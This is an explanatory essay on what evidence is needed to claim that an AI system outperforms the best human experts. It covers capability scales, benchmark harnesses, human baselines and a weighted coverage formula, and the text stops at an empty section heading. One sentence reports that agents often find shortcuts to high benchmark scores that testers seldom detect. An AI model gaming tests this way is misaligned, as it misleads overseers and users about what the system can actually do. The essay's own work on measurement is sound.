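# When an AI system can be said to outperform the best human experts in a field, and what evidence that takes

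## What "superhuman" has been taken to mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), "superhuman" describes a system that does something better than humans do. Researchers long used the word for programs that play board games such as chess and Go. People now also use it for general-purpose systems that prove theorems, write software or answer questions in biology. The word has no agreed definition. Two people who accept the same evidence about a system can disagree about whether it is superhuman because one compares it with an average adult and the other with the best specialist alive. They may also have different achievements in mind, since people apply the word both to a single remarkable result and to years of better work across a profession.

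### The vocabulary of testing

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most serious work also involves a harness, which is software around the model that splits up a problem, calls tools or models many times and checks the work. With a harness, a model can act as an agent, taking many steps on its own towards a goal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. The setup can matter a great deal. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, but it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times before settling on an answer, at a cost of roughly $3,000 a puzzle, while a person can solve one for about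 $5.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In Anthropic's terms, a task is one problem with stated inputs and a stated criterion of success, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is whatever scores the attempt, which can be code, another model or a human expert. The score summarizes the grades, most simply as the percentage of tasks the system solved. The score therefore depends on what the grader checks. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. A grading rule can also be too narrow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

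Evaluating a system means comparing its score with another system's score, a fixed threshold or a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same test. A claim that a system is superhuman needs the human baseline. Testers do not yet make these comparisons in a uniform way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a shared leaderboard that other researchers built because the cost of running an agent varies with its harness, and because agents often find shortcuts to a high score that testers seldom detect. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

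### Better than whom

CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, scored higher than three of the four radiologists in its test and lower than the fourth. Four is a very small sample of experts. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, though, so CheXNet was very probably better at this than 99 percent of people. Whether it counts as superhuman depends on the comparison group, which could be all people or only radiologists.

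Published definitions differ just as much. The least demanding compare the system with a well-educated adult. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most mental work, because they outperform such an adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under only one of five families of definitions, the one based on task performance. It failed under three, and could not be judged under the economic family without data on whether machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the tally is only illustrative. The paper is on more solid ground in pointing out that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with what access and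 effort.

Other definitions compare the system with experts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, applies "super-human" to a system that performs roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a target called "top human-expert dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A tie would be enough to meet either definition, despite the word "dominating" in the second.

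The most demanding comparison is with whole organizations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reserves "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the imagined experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools keep raising the human standard, and people with unlimited tools could in theory build a superintelligence to do the task.

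Some researchers would drop the human comparison altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that systems which learn through self-play or large-scale search can surpass human performance without imitating people, and that tests built around human ability limit evaluation to the tasks humans happen to do. It proposes measuring how long a system takes to adapt to a new task. This is a reasonable complaint about how to steer research, but it is less useful to a hospital or software firm that has to decide whether a system now does better work than its best people.

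### Two published scales

The best-known scale comes from another Google DeepMind group. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by performance and separately by breadth. It has five levels of performance above level 0, which means no AI.

| Level | Performance required | Examples that Morris and colleagues give for narrow systems |
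|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
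| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles count only people who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the scale much stricter than a comparison with the general public, but level 4 is still some way short of the best experts. In a profession with 100,000 members, a system at the 99th percentile still has 1,000 people above it, and a claim about "the best human experts" concerns those people.

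This scale has only two categories of breadth. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A field such as mathematics or biology fits neither category well, because it is far wider than predicting the shape of a protein and far narrower than all mental work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a different ladder, which compares a system with the people who build or operate it. A strictly infrahuman system can do nothing that they cannot do. An infrahuman one is weaker than they are but occasionally surprises them, a par-human one wins some contests and loses others, and a high-human one performs like an exceptionally competent person. A superhuman system always wins. An efficient system is one whose results human advice no longer improves. A strongly superhuman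 system is better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways human masters do not understand. An optimal system plays perfectly. Yudkowsky does not treat the order as fixed. A system can be strongly superhuman overall but not efficient, because it still makes mistakes that a human master recognizes at once.

The same systems rank differently on the two scales. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo at level 4, one short of superhuman, while Yudkowsky saw the first signs of strongly superhuman play in the Go programs of 2017. They may differ partly because they had different versions in mind, since AlphaGo lost a game to a human champion in 2016 and its 2017 successor lost none. But even people who know the first scale well use "superhuman" loosely. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) restates the Morris thresholds and then rates AlphaGo superhuman. Genewein and colleagues also call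 AlphaGo superhuman, and two of them, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, co-wrote the paper that put it at level 4.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) shows another difference between the scales. A perfect program is at the top of Yudkowsky's ladder, but it can never reach level 5 because it cannot outperform all humans. Anyone with a little practice can also play perfectly and force a draw.

The efficient rung has no counterpart in the Morris levels. A system that beats every unaided expert is at level 5 whether or not an expert working alongside it would still improve the result. An employer who is thinking of removing the expert most needs to know whether the expert would improve it. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar test, which counts a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decide against it, partly because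 it is even harder to meet, and partly because readers could easily forget that people would still have to direct the system towards results they want.

### A feat, a lead on a test and a lead over a field

Suppose a system correctly proves a famous theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for fifty years, but its write-up credits a key step to the wrong paper. The proof is a superhuman feat despite the citation error. AI systems have now achieved feats of roughly this kind. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

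A feat shows that a system can do something at least once, with a particular harness and budget. It is weak evidence that the system will solve the next problem, because people hear only about the successes. If developers tried a system that solves one open problem in a hundred on 700 of them, it would produce about seven theorems and 693 unannounced failures. A human specialist with a much higher success rate might attempt only three problems in a career, and so solve fewer.

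A lead on a test removes much of this difficulty. The testers choose the tasks beforehand, the system and the human experts attempt the same ones, and failures count. If the system solves 90 of 100 new problems and the best mathematician solves 70, the system has a lead on that test. But the problems may not involve tracing a result to its source, so the system in the example could win easily and go on miscrediting other people's work. Scores can also mislead because of contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers are in the material a model has learned from or can look up. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

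A lasting lead over a field is a much larger claim. Mathematicians find proofs, choose problems, check each other's arguments, explain results and keep track of who proved what. To lead the field, a system has to be reliably ahead of the best people across a large, stated share of that work, and stay ahead while they try to catch up. By this standard, the bad citations count against the system. How heavily they count depends on how much of the field's work one takes such scholarship to be, and someone has to decide that before seeing the results.

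Morris and colleagues run into the same problem with general intelligence. They write that a system can be shown to fall short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. They also expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too, and they decline to name a figure. These remarks are hard to combine, because if a system may fail some tasks and keep its rating, a single failure cannot refute the rating. A critic and a defender can then argue about miscited papers indefinitely, whereas a figure, even a somewhat arbitrary one, would end the argument.

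"Levels of AGI" also warns that a system can perform worse in use than on a test. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, but suggests it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that brought out its best work.

### Who needs the answer, and what a mistake costs

AI developers have tied safety commitments to such judgments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "superhuman research-scientist agent" is one of two signs that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI does not state which scientists the agent must outperform, or at which tasks. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity is easier to apply because it lists things the model must do instead of comparing it with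 humans. For example, the model must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The cybersecurity threshold also illustrates the consequences of declaring a capability too early or too late. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and had delayed parts of the model's development and release. If the suspicion had been wrong, those weeks of disruption would have been unnecessary. A late declaration would have left a dangerous model under controls meant for a weaker one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which plans Google DeepMind's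 safety work around level 4 of the Morris scale, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an evidence dilemma, in which developers have to prepare for severe risks before clear evidence of the capability exists. A developer may therefore sensibly take precautions on evidence too weak to support a public claim of superiority.

Developers also have a commercial interest in reporting success. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had, by its own metrics, met a goal it had set itself, to build an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it.

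Governments face a similar choice with less information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to systems that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks. A government that wrongly believes such systems have arrived may stop training specialists it will still need. If it recognizes the change too late, it will regulate powerful systems with rules written for weak ones. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the definition of AGI can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation, which is a reason to ask who wrote a given definition.

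For forecasters, the wording can matter more than the evidence. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. These dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would think they describe nearly the same event. A forecaster who treats one feat as proof that AI leads across a whole field will score predictions as correct when they were not. One who never accepts any evidence as sufficient will keep predicting distant dates for something that has already happened.

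Misjudging whether a system is superhuman most directly harms employers and the people they serve. In medicine, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) finds that there is still inadequate evidence that AI is superior to clinicians' judgment, yet the belief is already widespread and the human reviewer increasingly just signs off on the machine's decision. If the belief is false in some specialty, patients lose the check that would have caught the errors. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a comparable danger in emergencies, when an organization relies on a seemingly superhuman translation system for a language it supports poorly. Patients are also harmed when a hospital waits too long and keeps a weaker human reader in charge after a system has become reliably better, because the hospital will miss diagnoses it could have made.

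## Writing the claim so that it can be tested

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. Noam Brown, who works there, said the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", as the newsletter thezvi reported. His claim is hard to disprove because he named neither the domains nor the people he had in mind. The same claim would be true of a pocket calculator, if long division counts as a domain. A critic could find a hundred fields in which specialists still beat Astra without contradicting him.

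*Position* (2026), a paper about claims that a system is the best available, notes that researchers have long studied the fragility of test scores but have paid far less attention to the wording used to report them. To make a claim of superiority testable, its author has to specify seven things before the test: the exact system, the domain, the reference experts, the margin, the resources each side gets, the amount of human help, and the result that would count against the claim. Brown's remark specifies roughly one of these and part of another.

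### The terms of the contest

Different models can share a product name, so the name alone does not identify the system tested. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, even with the smaller of its two computing budgets. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the puzzles, reports that the released model scored 41 percent at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium, and often failed to return an answer at high.

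The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the test, consists of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's predecessor scored at most 62.7 percent with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent, and 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting at "none". Results from both harnesses are legitimate, and ARC Prize now publishes both with labels. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8 percent for an older OpenAI model, used a different harness for each model. A claim therefore needs to include the model version, the reasoning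 setting and the harness.

The reference experts need a name too. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for any skill at puzzles, and for each level it is the median number of actions among those who finished. Astra may well be ahead of the best puzzle solvers too, but a comparison with the public cannot establish that. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, used a much stronger group. Their professionals had at least four years of experience and 14 on average. They were still good practitioners, and not necessarily the best in their occupations. (The next section deals with how to find and measure the best.)

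The margin is how far ahead the system must be for the lead to count. Patwardhan and colleagues' headline figure adds ties to wins, and by that count the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6 percent. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent, and OpenAI described it as performing at or above human expert level on well-specified tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. "At or above" sets the margin at zero, which is enough to claim parity. To claim superiority, the margin should be the smallest lead that would change someone's decision. It can differ between kinds of work, since a one-point drop in missed tumors is worth having but a one-point gain in slide quality probably is not.

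The claim also needs to state how much time and money each side can use, and which tools. Even comparisons between two models often don't meet this standard. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum, and Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. Comparisons with people can be more unequal. In one experimental harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solvers and search programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games, while the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those runs as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

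Testers can give both sides identical tools or let each side use its usual ones. The second option is closer to real work, but many experts now usually work with an AI model. If they may use the system under test, the contest measures whether people can still improve on that system rather than whether it beats unaided people. Whether people can improve on a system is Yudkowsky's test for its efficiency. Both results are worth knowing, and testers have to tell readers which one they measured.

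Human help is easy to overlook because much of it happens before the test starts. Someone writes the instructions, and someone may also step in when the system gets stuck or choose the best of several answers. Aguilera Briones observes that a judge cannot apply a definition of AGI that doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough, and the same is true of a claim that a system outperforms experts. Patwardhan and colleagues gave models the full context of each task in the prompt. They acknowledge that in real jobs people often have to work out what the task is, and found that the models did worse with less context. They also raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a better prompt and some changes to the harness. If a person gives this kind of help in ordinary use, the credit belongs to the person and the system together.

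Finally, whoever makes the claim has to say what result would defeat it. Aguilera Briones makes this point about definitions, arguing that no system can pass one that no system could fail. In practice, the claimant needs to give a number, a date by which the test will be complete, and a rule that every run counts once it has started, so that a developer can't dismiss bad runs as practice.

### Dividing a field into weighted task families

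Testers can test a field such as translation or biology only through its tasks, so they need a list of the task families that make up the field and a weight for each family's share. Translation might consist of technical manuals, contracts, news, live interpreting and fiction. Different ways of setting the weights favor different work.

The simplest way to weight the tasks in a field is by hours worked. If translators spend 30 percent of their time on manuals, manuals get 30 percent of the weight. Hours are fairly easy to survey and hard to dispute, but they favor routine work. A mathematician may spend a few hours on the idea that makes a paper worth reading and six weeks writing it up, so the writing would get most of the weight.

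Weighting work by its economic value corrects for some of this, since clients pay more for an hour of scarce skill. But AI itself changes prices. Once a system does a kind of work cheaply, the price of that work falls and so does its weight, so the system's success would shrink its measured share of the field. Wages are also a poor measure of the value of basic research, because the person who makes a discovery seldom collects what it is worth.

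Experts can account for importance that neither hours nor prices reflect. Each practitioner on a panel divides 100 points among the families, and the testers average the answers. But panels can be biased towards prestigious work and towards work that the panelists do themselves.

Patwardhan and colleagues combined several of these measures. In each sector that contributes more than 5 percent of US GDP, they chose occupations by total wages, keeping only those whose work is mostly digital. To judge this, they weighted each occupation's tasks by the ratings for relevance, importance and frequency in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They valued each test task at its estimated hours multiplied by the median hourly wage. But the 220 tasks behind the headline win rates include five from every occupation, so each occupation has the same weight in the result regardless of its total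 wages.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider it a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's effects are spread so unevenly over the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 domains in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track progress in AI, but it would be a poor way to weight a claim about a profession, because task families would count according to how useful AI is expected to be in them rather than their place in the profession's work.

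Whichever weights the testers choose, families that nobody has tested must keep their weight and count as not yet shown. GDPval leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. A legal test with the same gaps could not support a claim about all of law, however well the system drafted. Testers should also check that no two families test the same ability. *BenchScope* (2026) found that scores on two popular benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so a ranking that counts both gives double weight to a single ability. It also found that removing MMLU-Pro from a set of six benchmarks moved the model in first place to fourth.

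### The coverage formula

With families and weights in hand, the testers estimate the system's lead over the best expert in each family. They also calculate a lower confidence limit for the lead, which is the lowest value that the data leave reasonably plausible (a later section explains how). Coverage, C, is the total weight of the families in which this limit is above the margin:

C = Σ wᵢ, over the families i in which L(AIᵢ − best expertᵢ) > m

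Here wᵢ is the weight of family i, L is the lower confidence limit and m is the margin. The weights add up to 1. The following result for translation is invented. Scores are out of 100, and the margin is 5 points.

| Task family | Weight | AI minus best expert | Lower confidence limit | Counts towards C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical manuals | 30% | +24 | +20 | Yes |
| Contracts | 25% | +11 | +7 | Yes |
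| News | 25% | +1 | −3 | No |
| Live interpreting | 12% | −15 | −20 | No |
| Fiction | 8% | −22 | −28 | No |

The system leads in families that hold 55 percent of the weight, ties in 25 percent and trails in 20 percent, so its coverage is 55 percent. Suppose the testers announced in advance that "a substantial part of translation" would mean at least 50 percent coverage and "translation" at least 80 percent. They can then say that the system outperforms the best translators in a substantial part of their work, but not that it outperforms them at translation. Both thresholds are conventions, and another panel could reasonably choose 60 and 90 percent, but the thresholds must be fixed before anyone sees the results.

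The plain weighted average of the system's leads in this example is 6.6 points, which is more than the margin, so a careless reader would conclude that the system beats the best translators overall. If a new version increases its lead on manuals from 24 points to 40 but falls from 15 points behind to 50 behind on interpreting, the average lead rises to 7.2 points, although the system has become useless for interpreting. Coverage stays at 55 percent, because a bigger lead in a family that already counts adds nothing to it.

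*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes averages, because they can be high despite near-zero performance in key areas. It recommends a series of means that penalize low scores more and more heavily. If a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, the ordinary mean is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.18, and the strictest version, the minimum, is 0.1. These are good measures of how even a system's abilities are, but they don't show whether it outperforms any human, since a system with very uneven abilities could still be ahead of the best human in each of them.

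The closest published relative of the coverage formula comes from Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. Chojecki compares a system with groups of experts under identical constraints, including a cap on prices. For each task family he divides the system's average lead by the standard error of that lead, and the family counts if the result reaches a published threshold, such as 2. His coverage is the share of families that count, and his superintelligence level requires at least 95 percent. (He adds a condition that every family must pass, which makes the 95 percent redundant, as he acknowledges.)

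This measure has two problems when used for a claim about a profession. First, it counts all families equally, so the result depends on how finely the field is divided. In the translation example, the system leads in two families out of five, or 40 percent. If the testers split technical manuals into medical, mechanical and software manuals, and the system leads in all three, the same system now leads in four out of seven, or 57 percent. With weights, the three new families would share the original 30 percent and coverage would not change. Second, his margin measures how certain a lead is, not how large. If the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 100 tasks has a standard error of 2 points, and a lead of 4 points is enough to count. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.4 points is enough, so a developer could reach 95 percent coverage with leads too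 small for any client to notice.

The weighted formula treats a narrow miss and a disaster alike, so it is better to publish all three shares, here 55, 25 and 20 percent, than coverage alone. In some fields the testers should also set a minimum standard for every family. If a system is to replace hospital interpreters, for example, dangerous mistakes in any one family should rule it out, whatever that family's weight.

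### Cost and speed

In December 2024, o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles well but cost far more than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares two runs, one with six attempts at each puzzle and one with 1,024. The extra attempts raised the score from 75.7 to 87.5 percent, the time from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes a puzzle, and the cost from $26 to $4,560 a puzzle, at prices that ARC Prize updated a year later. Average online workers solve about 64 percent of a comparable set, so o3 was more accurate, but at the higher setting it cost about 900 times as much as a person paid $5 a puzzle. ARC Prize has required a cost figure with every score since then.

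GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 98.5 percent on the same version of the test at 17 cents a puzzle, according to the ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes. In just under two years, accuracy rose by 11 points, while the price fell from about 900 times the human price to about a thirtieth of it. A single score combining cost and accuracy would have put o3 far below human level in 2024, and would have hidden the more informative fact that it had the ability and was only too expensive.

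A claim of superiority should be about quality under a stated budget, with cost and speed reported separately. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-5.2. It reported the share of GDPval tasks on which the model at least matched professionals, and separately stated that the model worked more than 11 times as fast at under 1 percent of the cost. A much lower price does not make up for worse work in surgery, though it might in subtitling, and the buyer can judge that better than the tester.

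Some claims need not specify a budget. If a system proves a famous conjecture, it hardly matters whether the run cost $500 or $5 million, so the claim should be worded as one about what is possible at any price. A claim about a profession should specify a budget, because employers have to pay for every task.

Even the cost of the human work can be calculated in more than one way. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. It also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain for that long would cost 0.067 cents a game. The wage is the right figure for an employer, who should also add the cost of checking to the cost of the AI system. Patwardhan and colleagues modeled a procedure in which an expert reviews the system's output, has the system try again if the output is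 unsatisfactory, and does the job personally if the retries fail. The expert's time is then part of the system's cost, and for difficult work it could be most of it.

### Whoever picks the tasks

One objection is that whoever chooses the tasks can determine the result. Aguilera Briones argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is usually chosen by the party making the claim. For example, a company that wanted its system to lead in translation could list eight kinds of manual and only one kind of novel.

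There is good evidence that the choice of questions and weights affects how AI models rank against each other. *BenchScope* varied the weights on a set of benchmarks at random and found that the leader changed in 38 percent of trials, with 23 different models coming first at least once. The leader changed in 12 percent of trials when the weights were close to equal and in 63 percent when they were very uneven. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that different ways of sampling questions moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5 points in Korean, enough to reverse some comparisons between pairs of models. A comparison between a model and a human expert who score 3 points apart could be reversed in the same way.

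Kan and colleagues publish two GDPx leaderboards. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the main one with 19.3 percent. The second drops cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because safety filters sometimes block Astra and Fable 5.2 in those domains, and it gives partial credit for unfinished work. Kan and colleagues say one could argue that either is the correct one. Someone who claims that a system outperforms experts has to choose whether the claim is about what a customer gets, in which case a refusal is a failure, or about what the system can do, in which case the testers need a version without the filters.

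One reply is to have outsiders, such as a professional society or a standards body, set the list of families and their weights before they know which systems will take the test. Aguilera Briones would add that nobody may change the structure afterwards without declaring it, that changes should apply only to future results, and that readers should be told who wrote the test, who profits from a pass, who certifies the result and who may revise the rules. He says that when a developer chooses its own benchmark, one interested party has both written and marked the test, but that this does not make the result false.

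Outsiders help, but they have biases too. A translators' association has an interest in weighting fiction generously. People who build benchmarks like them to be hard, since an easy one is soon obsolete. Kan and colleagues, for example, consider difficulty the most notable feature of GDPx. If benchmark builders select tasks because current models fail at them, the list will understate how much of the field a system covers.

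The more convincing reply is to report several weightings and check whether the conclusion holds under each. In the translation example, weighting by hours worked gave 55 percent. Suppose that weighting by fees gives 60 percent, because translating contracts pays well, and that a panel of translators who care more about fiction and interpreting chooses weights that give 40 percent. The claim about a substantial part of translation then passes under two weightings and fails under the third, and its author should say so. The claim about translation as a whole fails under all three.

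One can also calculate how far the weights would have to move to change a verdict. If critics may raise or lower each family's hours by up to a fifth, coverage in the example can range from 45 to 65 percent, so reweighting could change the 50 percent verdict but not the 80 percent one. The objection is serious for systems that lead in about half of a field, but has much less force at the extremes. A system that leads in every listed family has full coverage under any weights, so a critic would have to name a family that the list left out, which would be useful.

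### Noam Brown's remark, rewritten

Brown may have meant mathematics, or several fields. The table uses mathematical research as an example. The numbers on the right are illustrative, and Brown might well choose others.

| Part of the claim | Brown's wording | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| System | "GPT-6.2 Astra" | The version of November 17, 2026, at a stated reasoning setting, as a $20 subscriber gets it, with no added harness |
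| Domain | "some domains" | Mathematical research, in six task families that a mathematical society lists and weights beforehand |
| Reference experts | "top human intelligence" | Leading specialists in each family, whom the society names |
| Margin | "surpasses" | A lower confidence limit more than 5 points above the best specialist, in families with at least 50 percent of the weight |
| Time, tools and money | "$20/month" | Five working days a problem for each side, the same literature and software, and the plan's normal usage limits for Astra |
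| Human help | Not stated | The same written problem for both sides, with no hints and nobody choosing among Astra's answers |
| Result that defeats it | Not stated | Coverage below 50 percent on the first full run |

The price is the most specific part of Brown's claim, and it makes the claim harder to meet because a $20 plan limits usage. One admirer of Astra whom thezvi quotes complains of reaching the limit too quickly. If Astra needs more computing than the plan allows to beat the best specialists, Brown's claim is false as worded, although a claim that allowed a larger budget might be true.

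The main results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compare Astra with other models, including its predecessor and Claude Fable 5.2. This launch material would not establish whether Astra outperforms the best human experts, because the best model at a task can still be worse at it than a good human.

Brown could fairly object that the table makes his remark more ambitious than it was. He said "some domains", which is closer to requiring that Astra lead in at least one of the six families. That is a legitimate requirement, but Astra is more likely to meet it by chance. If its true lead were exactly 5 points in all six families, it should pass in none of them. With 95 percent confidence limits, it would still have a 5 percent chance of passing in each family, and about a 26 percent chance of passing in at least one if the tests are independent. He would do better to name the family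 before the test.

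## Measuring the best human experts

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives two published scores for human experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. People who had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant subjects scored 81 percent, while PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 70 percent. A system that scores 75 percent has therefore outperformed the second group but not the first. Nobody chose either group as the best in its field, so even a score of 90 percent would not show how the system compares with the best experts.

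### Running a human baseline

Testers who want to measure the best experts in a field have to seek them out through prizes, competition results and nominations by other specialists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This suits a comparison with ordinary human ability, but such a sample will contain hardly any leading mathematicians. A small random sample from within a profession will usually miss the top too. The best of n randomly chosen members stands, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up the profession, so the best of three is at about the 75th percentile, and it takes 99 people to reach the 99th.

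Evaluators then have to check that the recruits are good at the particular work in the test. A degree is a fairly weak check, and a short qualifying exercise is better. The questions also need to match each recruit's specialty, because a biologist's poor score in physics is no evidence about the limits of human skill. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and models to predict the results of experiments, matched participants to questions in their own subfields.

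Even a very good expert can do badly in an unfamiliar format. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends a small pilot to check that people understand the instructions, a random order of items, and some easy items that show who has stopped concentrating. Jaffe and Sherburn prepared their experts more thoroughly for *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well a researcher designs experiments in AI development while a fixed coding agent does the programming. They recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before seeing the full task. This preparation removes a disadvantage for the experts, because a model has already absorbed much of that literature in training.

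Pay affects how hard people try, which can greatly change a comparison. The research group METR compares AI agents with people on tasks of different lengths. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives little weight to its own figures on how reliably people succeeded, because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses using those figures anyway to find the longest tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 is at least as reliable as the humans. The result is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the result falls to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

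The AI and the experts also need the same test items and, unless the claim specifies otherwise, the same time and tools. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each side 40 hours of computing on one chip, 120 hours of elapsed time and the same coding agent, and did not let the humans use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Such a ban needs enforcement, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology test, used screenshots to catch people who consulted a model. Identical conditions can still favor one side, for instance because only the humans get tired. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that professionals know far more about the background to their own work than its participants know about the test tasks, so its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs.

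Finally, testers should publish the spread of human scores as well as the mean. Two fields may both average 70, even if everyone in one scores between 68 and 72 while scores in the other run from 40 to 100. With few participants, the spread is uncertain. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance based on five people and 37 questions, though it gives the 86th percentile or higher as a more cautious statement. Locating the 98th percentile from five people requires assuming a shape for the whole distribution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to describe the human sample, how they recruited participants and got them to perform, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline should explain why.

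### The SuperGLUE audit

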